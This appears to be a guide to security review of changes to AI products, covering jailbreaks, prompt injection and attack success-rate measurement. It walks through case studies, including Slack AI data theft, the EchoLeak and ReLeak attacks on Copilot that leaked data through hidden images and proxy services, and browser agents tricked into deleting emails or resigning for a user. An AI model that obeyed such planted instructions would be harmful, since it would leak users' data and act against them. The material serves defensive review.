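# Security review of changes to AI products: what to check before a new feature, system prompt or model goes live

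## What changes in an AI product, and what a security review asks

An AI product is software built around a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts, one small piece at a time, what text should follow. Companies keep changing these products after launch by connecting a new data source, rewording the model's instructions, swapping in a newer model, or loosening a filter that was blocking harmless questions. In change approval, someone with authority decides whether a proposed change to a live product may go out. Security review is the part of change approval in which reviewers check what an attacker could do after the change that they could not do before.

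A change to an AI product can add a new attack vector, which is a route by which an attacker can make the product do harm, such as a document it reads or a tool it can call. It can also stop an existing defence from working, even if the attack vectors stay the same and nobody touched the defence itself.

### The parts of an assistant

A customer of an online furniture shop might ask the assistant on its website, "Where is my sofa?" The model that writes the answer receives much more text than this question. The system prompt comes before the question and contains standing instructions from the shop, which is the operator, such as to be polite, stick to furniture, and never promise a delivery date the warehouse hasn't confirmed. The model also receives retrieved data, such as help pages and product reviews that the shop's software looks up and adds because they seem relevant. If the product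 has a memory, the model also receives notes from the customer's earlier conversations.

The model can only produce text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are functions in the shop's ordinary software that do things like look up an order or issue a refund. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the software carries it out. Permissions determine which requests the software will carry out, for instance only those about the logged-in customer's own orders. The product may also use classifiers, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous.

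Companies divide AI products into components in different ways. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, covers agents, which are models that plan a step, act, look at the result and repeat until the task is done. It divides an agent into four components: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment, which determines which files and systems the model can reach. Anthropic observes that most policy discussion is about the model, but that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through careless instructions or a tool with too much access.

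### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user enters an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a visitor to the furniture site might get the assistant to draft a convincing scam email by saying he is writing a crime novel.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. They plant instructions in text the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. For example, a stranger might post a sofa review that ends with a note telling any AI assistant to send customers to a web address to "confirm" their card number. When a customer asks whether the sofa is comfortable, the shop's software retrieves the review and the assistant passes the address on. The victim is the customer, who has done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*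 similarly defines the attack as a third party misleading the model.

In March 2024, the programmer Simon Willison objected to people confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection, writing that the two "are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). Usage still varies, and some researchers also count a user's message that imitates the system prompt as a prompt injection. The distinction matters to a reviewer because the risk of jailbreaks depends on who can talk to the product, while the risk of prompt injections depends on what the product reads.

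Prompt injection is also the harder of the two to rule out by design, because the model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. In SQL injection, a similar-looking problem in web applications, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security professionals against expecting the same remedy for prompt injection. It gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text, and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything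 before it. If the CV contains a hidden line saying to approve the candidate, nothing inside the model marks that line as data.

Developers label the text by wrapping the user's message in one kind of tag and a fetched web page in another, and they train the model to give each its proper authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the model's internal activity reflects these labels. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the tag from that activity. Because the words never varied, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then put a short conversation about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, entirely inside user tags. The probes still gave the reasoning passages an 85 percent probability of being reasoning and a 2 percent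 probability of being user text, which showed that how the text sounded had overridden its label.

That was one conversation with one model, though the researchers report the same pattern in others. Their results from 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through planted text matter more for security. The success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking to 70 percent where they measured the most.

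David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, the way they can prevent SQL injection. OpenAI takes a similar view of its own products, writing that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Reviewers who wait for proof that no injection can work will therefore never approve anything that reads outside text. They have to assess how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do.

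### Four kinds of change and four places for a defence

Changes to the furniture assistant come in four kinds. A feature change lets it read or do something new, such as view customers' photos or use a refund tool. A system prompt change rewords its instructions. A model change replaces the model, often because the supplier has released a new version. A safeguard change alters a defence, for example by raising the score at which a classifier blocks a message. One release can contain several of these changes, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a problem.

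Even features that look passive, such as memory, deserve suspicion. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that an injected instruction that gets into stored notes will load again every time the agent starts. The same post points out that a product can change without anyone on the product team proposing it, because a tool that runs on another company's servers can behave differently at any time after the team has approved it.

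The shop has mitigations against all this, meaning measures that make an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. It can put them in four places.

The supplier can train the model to recognise planted instructions and ignore them. The shop can put a defence in the prompt, for example by marking clearly where outside text begins and ends, which David C accepts makes injection harder. It can also add a classifier to separate malicious input from normal input, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, which resemble a con more than a rogue command. One such attack, an email that outside researchers reported in 2025, posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's details. It worked in half of the test runs.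 To catch it, a filter would have to recognise that the email was deceptive, often without the context needed to tell.

The last place is permissions, which OpenAI explains by comparing the assistant to a human customer service agent. A firm that lets staff give refunds expects some customers to fool them, so it sets a refund limit in software that customers can't talk their way past. The furniture shop can do the same for its assistant. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who writes a sofa review can't issue refunds, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it reads the review.

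Training, prompts and classifiers shape what a model tends to do, as Anthropic puts it, while limits on access decide what it can do. A refund ceiling of £50 holds even if the model has been fooled, and it still holds after a model change. But an assistant with a low ceiling hands more customers over to human staff, and a refund ceiling doesn't stop the model from giving out a scammer's web address.

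### How software teams approve a change

Software teams were approving changes long before language models arrived. If an engineer at the shop wants to add the refund tool, she writes a proposal describing what will change and why. The team then does an impact analysis to find out which other systems the tool touches and who loses money if it fails. AWS's guidance *Design adaptive approval workflows without compromising safety* lists risk assessment and impact analysis among the things an approval process should account for. Someone other than the engineer then reviews the work, so that no one person controls the whole change. This rule is called segregation of duties. After automated tests run, someone decides whether to approve the change. By then the team should also have a plan for rollback, which means returning the live product to an earlier approved version if the change goes wrong.

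Opinions differ on how heavy a review should be. Traditionally, a board of senior people outside the team reviewed changes. DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, found no evidence in 2019 that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Boards slowed teams down, and slower teams released bigger batches of changes, which the research linked to more failures. DORA recommends review by colleagues, automated tests and monitoring, with closer scrutiny for changes that look risky. This is sensible advice for an AI product too, provided that the tests detect the problems that matter. However, DORA measured how often changes fail in service, and a change can work as intended in service while still making the product vulnerable to attack.

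A pre-launch checklist is a fixed list of requirements that a team checks once, before a product first goes live. The furniture shop's checklist might require that the assistant refuse a set of harmful requests and that customers' data be encrypted.

### Why AI products strain the process

One sentence of English can change how an AI product behaves, but the ordinary process is based on the assumption that behaviour changes when code changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how this happened in April 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Engineers added a line to its system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression (a loss relative to the baseline, the last approved version), and the line was released on April 16.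 After users complained that the product had become worse, the team removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for two models. The team removed the line on April 20.

A few weeks earlier, users of the same product had objected when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, and Anthropic reversed the change. Neither change involved retraining a model. The changes reduced coding quality, and the post reports no security failure, but a similar change could accidentally weaken a defence that depends on the model's behaviour. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

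The other strain is that one input can produce different outputs. Part of this is deliberate, since products usually pick each next token with some adjustable randomness. But outputs also vary at "temperature 0", the setting at which the model should always choose the most likely token and so repeat itself exactly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

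The answers varied because servers process many people's requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the token the model chooses. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers came out identical, but the model ran more slowly. On an ordinary service, a planted instruction that fails in the morning may succeed in the afternoon because the servers are busier. A single passed test is therefore weak evidence, and reviewers have to repeat tests and measure how often the attack succeeds.

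### Attack success rate

Security testers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. Suppose the shop's testers write 100 fake sofa reviews, each with a planted instruction to issue a refund, and show each to the assistant once. An attempt succeeds if the assistant calls the refund tool. If it does so for two of the reviews, the rate is 2 percent.

Real attackers try more than once. If a fake review had a 2 percent chance of success on each of 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. A success rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the attack, the number of attempts and how success was judged. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports attack success rates on a prompt injection benchmark of roughly 0.1 percent for single attempts and around 5 to 6 percent after 100 attempts by an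 attacker who adapts to the model's responses.

Published comparisons often ignore the difference. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that credited a new jailbreak with 89 percent and an older one with 31 percent. The new method had 392 tries at each request and the old one had a single try. The team, most of them at Microsoft Research, also put 160 supposedly forbidden questions to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each on a very random setting and with no jailbreak whatever. For 83 percent of the questions at least one answer counted as a success. (Many of the questions were innocuous, including one asking for tips on adult dating apps, so that figure also shows what a poor set of test questions does to a rate.)

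The useful comparison for approving a change runs the same attacks, the same number of times, on the baseline and the changed version. The method for judging whether an attack succeeded also needs checking. This is easy in the shop's test, because the refund tool either ran or didn't. When success means that an answer was harmful, testers often use another model as the judge, and that model makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks succeed half the time. The judge is right in 80 percent of cases on both, but it errs towards "harmful" on one and towards "harmless" on the other, so on average it reports success rates of 60 percent and 46 percent. If those were the old and new versions of a product, a reviewer would see a 14-point difference even though security hadn't changed.

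## Features that read outside text: Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack, answers employees' questions about their company's conversations. It searched only messages until August 14, 2024, when Slack extended its search to uploaded documents and files in connected services such as Google Drive. The change gave the assistant no new way to act, so a reviewer could easily have approved it without close scrutiny.

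That same day PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for the AI in other companies' software, privately told Slack that an attacker could steal data through the assistant. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes the attack, which needed only the assistant's ability to read messages and write answers.

### How data could leave Slack AI

Every member of a Slack workspace can search its public channels, but only invited members can read a private one. In PromptArmor's demonstration, an employee had saved an API key, a kind of password that programs use, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker had an ordinary account in the same workspace and couldn't see that channel. They created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction in it.

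Later the employee asked Slack AI for the key. The assistant searched everything the employee had permission to read, which included public channels the employee had never joined. It found both the key and the planted instruction, and Slack's software passed them to the model together. The model followed the instruction and showed the employee an error message with a link for logging in again. The link's web address contained the key, and clicking it would send the key to the attacker's server.

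The attacker didn't have to know what the secret was or where the employee kept it. The theft would also have been hard to trace, because Slack AI should cite every message behind an answer but cited only the employee's own private channel. In another test, where it passed on a phishing link, it did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random.

On August 19, Slack told PromptArmor that it considered the evidence insufficient. It said that any member can search public channels and that "This is intended behavior." Slack was right about who can read public messages, but the attack depended on who could write one and on the model reading that message alongside someone's secret.

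Slack issued a patch on August 20, the day the findings became public. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) said that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an account in the same workspace could phish users for certain data. It reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data and didn't explain what the patch had changed.

The attack had required an account, but file search may have removed that limit. An outsider could hide an instruction in a PDF, for instance in white text on a white page, and wait for an employee to download the file and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor finished testing before August 14 and never tried this attack, but thought it highly likely to work. Slack AI was already vulnerable when it read only messages, so the case doesn't prove that file search made it vulnerable. If PromptArmor was right, file search greatly increased the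 number of people who could attack it.

Comparing attack success rates before and after a change could miss an increase in the number of possible attackers. A planted instruction might work equally often on both versions, even if the change lets anyone who can get a file to the company's staff plant one, when previously only the staff could. To find this, reviewers have to trace where the text comes from.

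### EchoLeak: from an outside email to an outside server

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for Microsoft's office software that answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files, internal websites and chats. Only employees can use it, but outsiders could reach the model directly by emailing an employee.

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, reported an attack on Copilot to Microsoft. It published the attack that June under the name EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The team's own account is Ravia (2025), *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. "Zero-click" means that the victim only has to use Copilot as usual and doesn't have to open the attacker's email or click on anything.

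The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft trained to detect prompt injections. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia points out that such classifiers are hard to train because good examples of real attacks are scarce and an injection can be about any subject, in any tone or language.

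The email then sat in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it. Copilot retrieves text that seems relevant to the employee's question, so an email about one subject would rarely come up. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on many everyday subjects, such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in each. An ordinary question about any of those subjects could then bring the instructions into the model's context. Copilot had no defence at this step to keep outside email away from internal documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, counts this as a violation of least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should get only the access it needs.

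Once the email was in the context, its instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it in a web address. The context could include the employee's earlier chats with Copilot and any files Copilot had fetched. Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text directs the model to use trusted data without the user's consent.

As a defence, Microsoft had Copilot remove links to outside websites from its answers before the employee could click them. However, the model writes its answers in Markdown, a formatting language that allows several ways of writing a link. The filter recognised the usual one, where the address follows the link text, but missed another that lists the address separately, like a footnote.

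The user still has to click a link, so the researchers replaced it with an image. A browser requests an image as soon as the answer appears, and if the image's web address contains a secret, the request sends the secret to the server at that address. The footnote style also got the image past the filter.

The last defence was Microsoft's content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images on the Copilot page. The list left out the attacker's server but included Microsoft's own services, some of which will fetch any address a visitor gives them. The researchers found one such service in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They found another in Teams that didn't require this. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server.

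The researchers also got Copilot to leave the email out of its references, so the employee would have had as little evidence of the attack as the one in the Slack demonstration. The email classifier assessed wording, the link filter recognised one notation, and the browser policy checked only the first address that a request went to. None of these defences tracked that a stranger's email was directing where the company's data went.

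Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Microsoft's entry in the public catalogue, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5, partly because Microsoft counted the harm as spreading beyond the flawed component and the database didn't. Both ratings are for an attack that requires no account and no action by the victim.

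The entry doesn't describe the fix. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content, and reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. Reddy and Gujral worked only from public material and didn't reproduce the attack, so these details of the fix are less certain than the attack path.

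### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), linking to Ravia's article, recognised a pattern he had already seen in a dozen products, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". A system is open to this kind of theft when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has some way to send data out. The attack needs all three, because without private data there is nothing to steal, without content that an attacker can write there is nowhere to plant an instruction, and without a way to send data out the attacker can't receive it.

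The two products met these conditions to different degrees before and after they gained new things to read.

| Product | Private data | Who can plant text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, messages only | Private channels and messages the user can read | Anyone with an account in the workspace | A link the user clicks |
| Slack AI with files | The same, plus uploaded files and connected drives | Probably also outsiders whose files a member uploads | A link the user clicks |
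| Microsoft 365 without Copilot | Mailbox, files and chats | Anyone who can send an email, but no assistant reads it | None through an assistant |
| Copilot before the 2025 fix | Mailbox, files and chats | Anyone who can send an email | An image the browser loads by itself |

Microsoft 365 had stored strangers' emails alongside confidential files for years. Before Copilot connected the two, an email could fool the employee who read it but couldn't trigger a search of the employee's files. Slack AI already met all three conditions before August 14, so a reviewer who only checked for those would have seen no difference when file search arrived. It is more useful to record who can plant text and how data can get out, then compare those entries with the baseline.

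The trifecta applies only to data theft, and prompt injections can do other kinds of harm. For example, the fake sofa review that sends the furniture shop's customers to a scam website works even if the assistant has no access to private data.

### Questions for a feature proposal

The proposal for a new feature should name every source the model will read and the least trusted person who can write to each one. This is often someone other than the person who supplies the text. For example, an employee may upload a PDF to Slack that anyone could have written.

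Outside text can also reach a model through a source that is easy to overlook, such as a link. *SearchLeak* (June 2026), from the data security company Varonis, describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time through its enterprise search. According to IT-Administrator's *Copilot verriet alles per Linkklick*, a link to Copilot's search page could contain a search query, which Copilot treated as an instruction. An attacker could therefore give the model instructions by getting an employee to click a link, and phishing filters didn't block the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft address.

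The proposal should also state whose permissions apply while the model reads. Copilot's search ran with all of the employee's permissions, so whoever wrote the query could reach the employee's emails, calendar and company files, including salary data and the one-time codes that protect other accounts. David C's rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads would have prevented this. Ravia compares this to ordinary software security, where a program with few privileges shouldn't be able to use the privileges of a program with many.

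The hardest part is listing the routes by which data can leave. Besides links and images, these include link previews, because chat services often fetch any web address that someone posts to show a preview of it. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, relays security researcher Johann Rehberger's warning that the preview alone can leak data if a chatbot posts an address containing a secret. Apps that post to Slack can switch these previews off. Any tool that sends a message or requests a web page is another route, and agents that act in a browser have many such routes.

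Reviewers also need to check whether the product filters an answer before the browser displays it. In SearchLeak, Copilot removed dangerous images from its answers, but the browser displayed each answer as the model wrote it and requested the image before the filter had removed it. The request went to Bing, which Copilot's browser policy allowed, and Bing forwarded it to the attacker. Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025. If Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak closed only the route through Teams, it left open routes through other domains on that list.

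If the furniture shop's assistant reads product reviews, anyone who can post a review can put instructions in the model's input. The assistant has the logged-in customer's permissions, so a planted instruction could make it retrieve that customer's address and past orders. The data could then leak through links, images in the chat window, or any tool that contacts another server.

### Can a useful assistant avoid the trifecta?

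Most useful assistants are useful because they meet all three conditions. An assistant has to read the mailbox to summarise it, and that includes outside email if the user wants to find a supplier's quote. At a press briefing in Tokyo in November 2026, Ori Lahav, a researcher at the data security company Rubrik, said that the same three elements make AI more useful and create the risk, and that all three keep expanding (HeadTopics, *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*). If reviewers rejected every feature that completes the trifecta, they would reject most of what customers want.

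But a review can narrow one condition without removing it. Reddy and Gujral suggest sorting sources by how far the company trusts them and building each answer from only one group. Copilot would answer from internal documents by default and read outside email only when the employee asks. It doesn't need payroll files in its context to summarise a supplier's email. This restriction makes the assistant less useful for questions that require both kinds of source, such as whether a supplier's quote fits an internal budget. An employee could approve each combination, but people who see many approval requests may stop reading them.

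Restricting where the product can send data usually inconveniences users less than restricting what it can read, since few of them need an answer to load images from unknown servers. Reddy and Gujral list defences in a table and credit four with stopping a zero-click leak. Three restrict which web addresses the product can contact, and the fourth asks a person to approve the use of outside content. They ran no experiments, so the table rests on reasoning, and it isn't fully consistent with their text. They write that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but in the table they don't credit an internal-only default with stopping the leak.

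A restriction also has to work in practice. In December 2026 the researchers who had found EchoLeak, by then working for Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how each began, like EchoLeak in 2025, with an email that got past Microsoft's injection defences, but sent the data out by a different route. One used an image that Bing fetched. Another had Copilot create a document containing a web address, which Microsoft's background systems later visited. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, that visit could happen after the employee had finished the chat, so a reviewer who watched only the chat window would have missed it.

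The remaining attack used the sandbox, a closed-off environment in which Copilot runs code. Microsoft had documented the sandbox as blocking outgoing traffic, but the researchers sent data out of it. Microsoft received the three reports between July 29 and August 20, 2026, and finished patching on November 15. Cato knew of no affected customers. Lahav's team had escaped from Copilot's code sandbox earlier that year. The sandbox had no internet connection of its own, but the machine it ran on did.

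So reviewers should test a proposal's claim that a route is closed by trying to send harmless data through it. They should repeat the test after later changes, since a new file type or code tool can open another route. Reddy and Gujral also recommend testing each new data source before and after release and turning every failure into a regression test.

There may be nobody who can list every service in Microsoft 365 that will fetch a web address on request, but the furniture shop, with a much smaller product, has a much better chance of listing its own. It can let the chat window show links only to its own pages and load images only from its own server, and check that none of those pages forwards visitors, or the data in a link, to an address someone else chose. A planted review could still get the assistant to ask a customer to copy their order details into an email to a stranger, but this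 would work only if the customer complied.

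## Features that let the model act: browser agents

The attackers in the Slack AI and Copilot cases wanted data. A browser agent gives attackers other ways to do harm. It is a model that works inside a web browser, where it looks at pages, clicks, types and opens further pages until it has finished the task. It usually works with the user's existing logins, so it can do most of what the user could do on any site where they are signed in.

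Suppose a customer asks a browser agent to buy a sofa from the furniture shop, and one of the reviews contains a planted instruction to change the delivery address. An assistant that only answers questions could mislead the customer, who might still notice, but the agent can change the address and place the order itself. The shop can't easily prevent this, because the order comes from the customer's own browser and account and looks like any other. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take.

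### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic announced a browser agent, an extension for Chrome, on August 25, 2025. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports that before the announcement the company ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and that without new mitigations the attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time. In one attack, an email made to look like it came from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. While processing the inbox, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

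Anthropic then let users decide which websites Claude could visit and had Claude ask before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. It blocked some categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. It also rewrote the system prompt to cover sensitive data and actions, and began testing classifiers that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. With these mitigations, the attack success rate fell to 11.2 percent.

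The testers ran all the tests in "autonomous mode", an experimental setting in which Claude asks users to confirm far fewer actions. The 11.2 percent therefore includes any attacks that users in the normal mode would have stopped by saying no.

Anthropic reported a separate result for four types of attack that exist only in browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields, web addresses or tab titles. The mitigations cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7 percent to 0. This result offers only limited reassurance, because Anthropic had worked on mitigations for these attacks in particular, and one in every nine attempts in the broader test still succeeded.

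Anthropic released the extension to 1,000 subscribers of its Max plan. It looked for testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or especially sensitive, and advised them to start with sites they trusted. This was a staged release, in which a company gives a change to a small group first and widens access only if the results are good. Anthropic did this because it believed internal tests can't reproduce what people ask for in practice or how malicious content appears on real pages.

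Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on November 24, 2025. By then it was reporting results against an attacker that tried and combined known techniques, with 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Sonnet 4, the new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 10.7 percent to 2.0 percent. Replacing Sonnet 4 with the newer Opus 4.5, while keeping the new safeguards, lowered the rate only to 1.4 percent. Anthropic wrote that even a 1 percent rate "still represents meaningful risk".

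Subscribers to the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans got access in December, and general release followed in 2026. Anthropic reports in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that it had meanwhile retired its original test, because no attack in it succeeded against the newest models, even without safeguards. The new test uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf. In this test, attacks on Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 succeeded 16.7 percent of the time. The two tests ran the model in different settings, so the 1.4 and 16.7 percent are not strictly comparable, but the November figure was evidently low largely because of the attacks Anthropic was using at the time.

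### An automated attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it came with a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep users attentive while the agent operates on sensitive sites. Users soon posted examples of successful prompt injections on social media.

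A company can look for prompt injection attacks itself instead of waiting for outsiders to find them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using a language model as the attacker. The attacker writes an instruction to plant and sends it to a simulator, which works out what the Atlas agent would do if it encountered the instruction. The simulator returns the agent's actions and full reasoning, which the attacker uses to revise the instruction. The attacker repeats this process several times before choosing a final version.

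OpenAI trained the attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attacks so that the model became better at producing them. This method suits attacks on agents, which may succeed only after a long series of actions. Some of the attacks it found took the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also has an advantage over criminals because it has access to the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

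In OpenAI's example, the attacker places an email in the user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent finds the email, follows its instructions, and resigns on the user's behalf without ever writing the reply.

OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, so that it learns to ignore them. The record of each attack can also reveal weaknesses elsewhere, such as in monitoring or the model's safety instructions. If OpenAI sees real attackers using a new technique, it can add the technique to the same process. In December 2025, it gave all Atlas users a newly trained model and stronger safeguards after the automated attacker found a new class of injection.

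An update like this changes both the model and the safeguards, so it needs its own security review even though its whole purpose is security. OpenAI's post doesn't include success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped.

The two companies also differ on whether people or automated systems find the best attacks. OpenAI says its automated attacker found strategies its human testers had missed, while Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. Neither published a direct comparison. A company with the budget for it has good reason to use both human and automated testing.

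### What the 2026 system cards report

Several developers now report results on the same prompt injection benchmark in their system cards, the documents that report their tests of new models. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks submitted to its public competitions. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, and it measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

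Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, gives a success rate of 0.1 percent for one attempt, 0.7 percent within 10 attempts and 1.0 percent within 15. Most of the successes came from tasks where the model operates a screen, which are the closest to browsing and had a rate of 4.1 percent within 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives 8.5 percent within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

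These rates hold only for one version of the benchmark. In July, the security expert Bruce Schneier discussed a chart in which Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0 percent (*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). By September, the two models' rates were 4.8 and 27.0 percent. Anthropic's September results include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, so the rates probably rose because the test had become harder. A reviewer who compared a new model's September result with an old model's July result could mistake a harder test for a regression, or miss a real improvement. Both companies avoided this by also reporting the older model's results on the newer test.

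Anthropic also has a test for browser agents alone, with 110 environments and 10 attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64 percent), across 10 environments. None succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on: probes that scan web content for planted instructions before the model acts on it, and a classifier that checks each action before it runs.

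Of the 29 successful attacks, 20 came after another safeguard had switched the model. When a classifier detects dangerous cybersecurity content, the product passes the request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened in 11 percent of attempts, or about 120. Roughly one in six of those attacks succeeded, compared with fewer than one in a hundred where Fable 5.1 handled everything itself. The attacks that set off the classifier may have been unusually strong, so the older model may not account for the whole gap. But the cybersecurity safeguard had sent users to a model that was more vulnerable to these attacks, and a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this.

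The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero for that model over 129 browser scenarios. However, zero successes in 1,100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent, even if every attempt was independent. The attacks in the current browser test were also written against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer ones, whereas a real attacker could write new attacks for the new model.

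Anthropic's coding tests suggest how much that could matter. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26 percent of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without injection safeguards. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the rate rose to 56.87 percent. With probes on, the rates were 2.05 and 12.80 percent. Anthropic considers this test much more generous to the attacker than real conditions, because the attacker practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Even so, the increase came from the better attacker, since the model was the same in both tests.

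### From one attempt to many

If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the formula used in the earlier sofa-review example. For Opus 5, with a 0.4 percent chance per attempt, this gives 5.8 percent for 15 attempts. The measured rate was 4.8 percent.

The formula becomes less accurate as the number of attempts grows. The table compares it with results for Opus 5 and two earlier models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, which are for the model operating a computer through its screen without safeguards.

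| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are lower because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. An attacker soon succeeds at the easy ones, and more attempts at the hard ones add little. So a reviewer shouldn't rely on the formula for large numbers of attempts, and should instead measure the rate at the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make.

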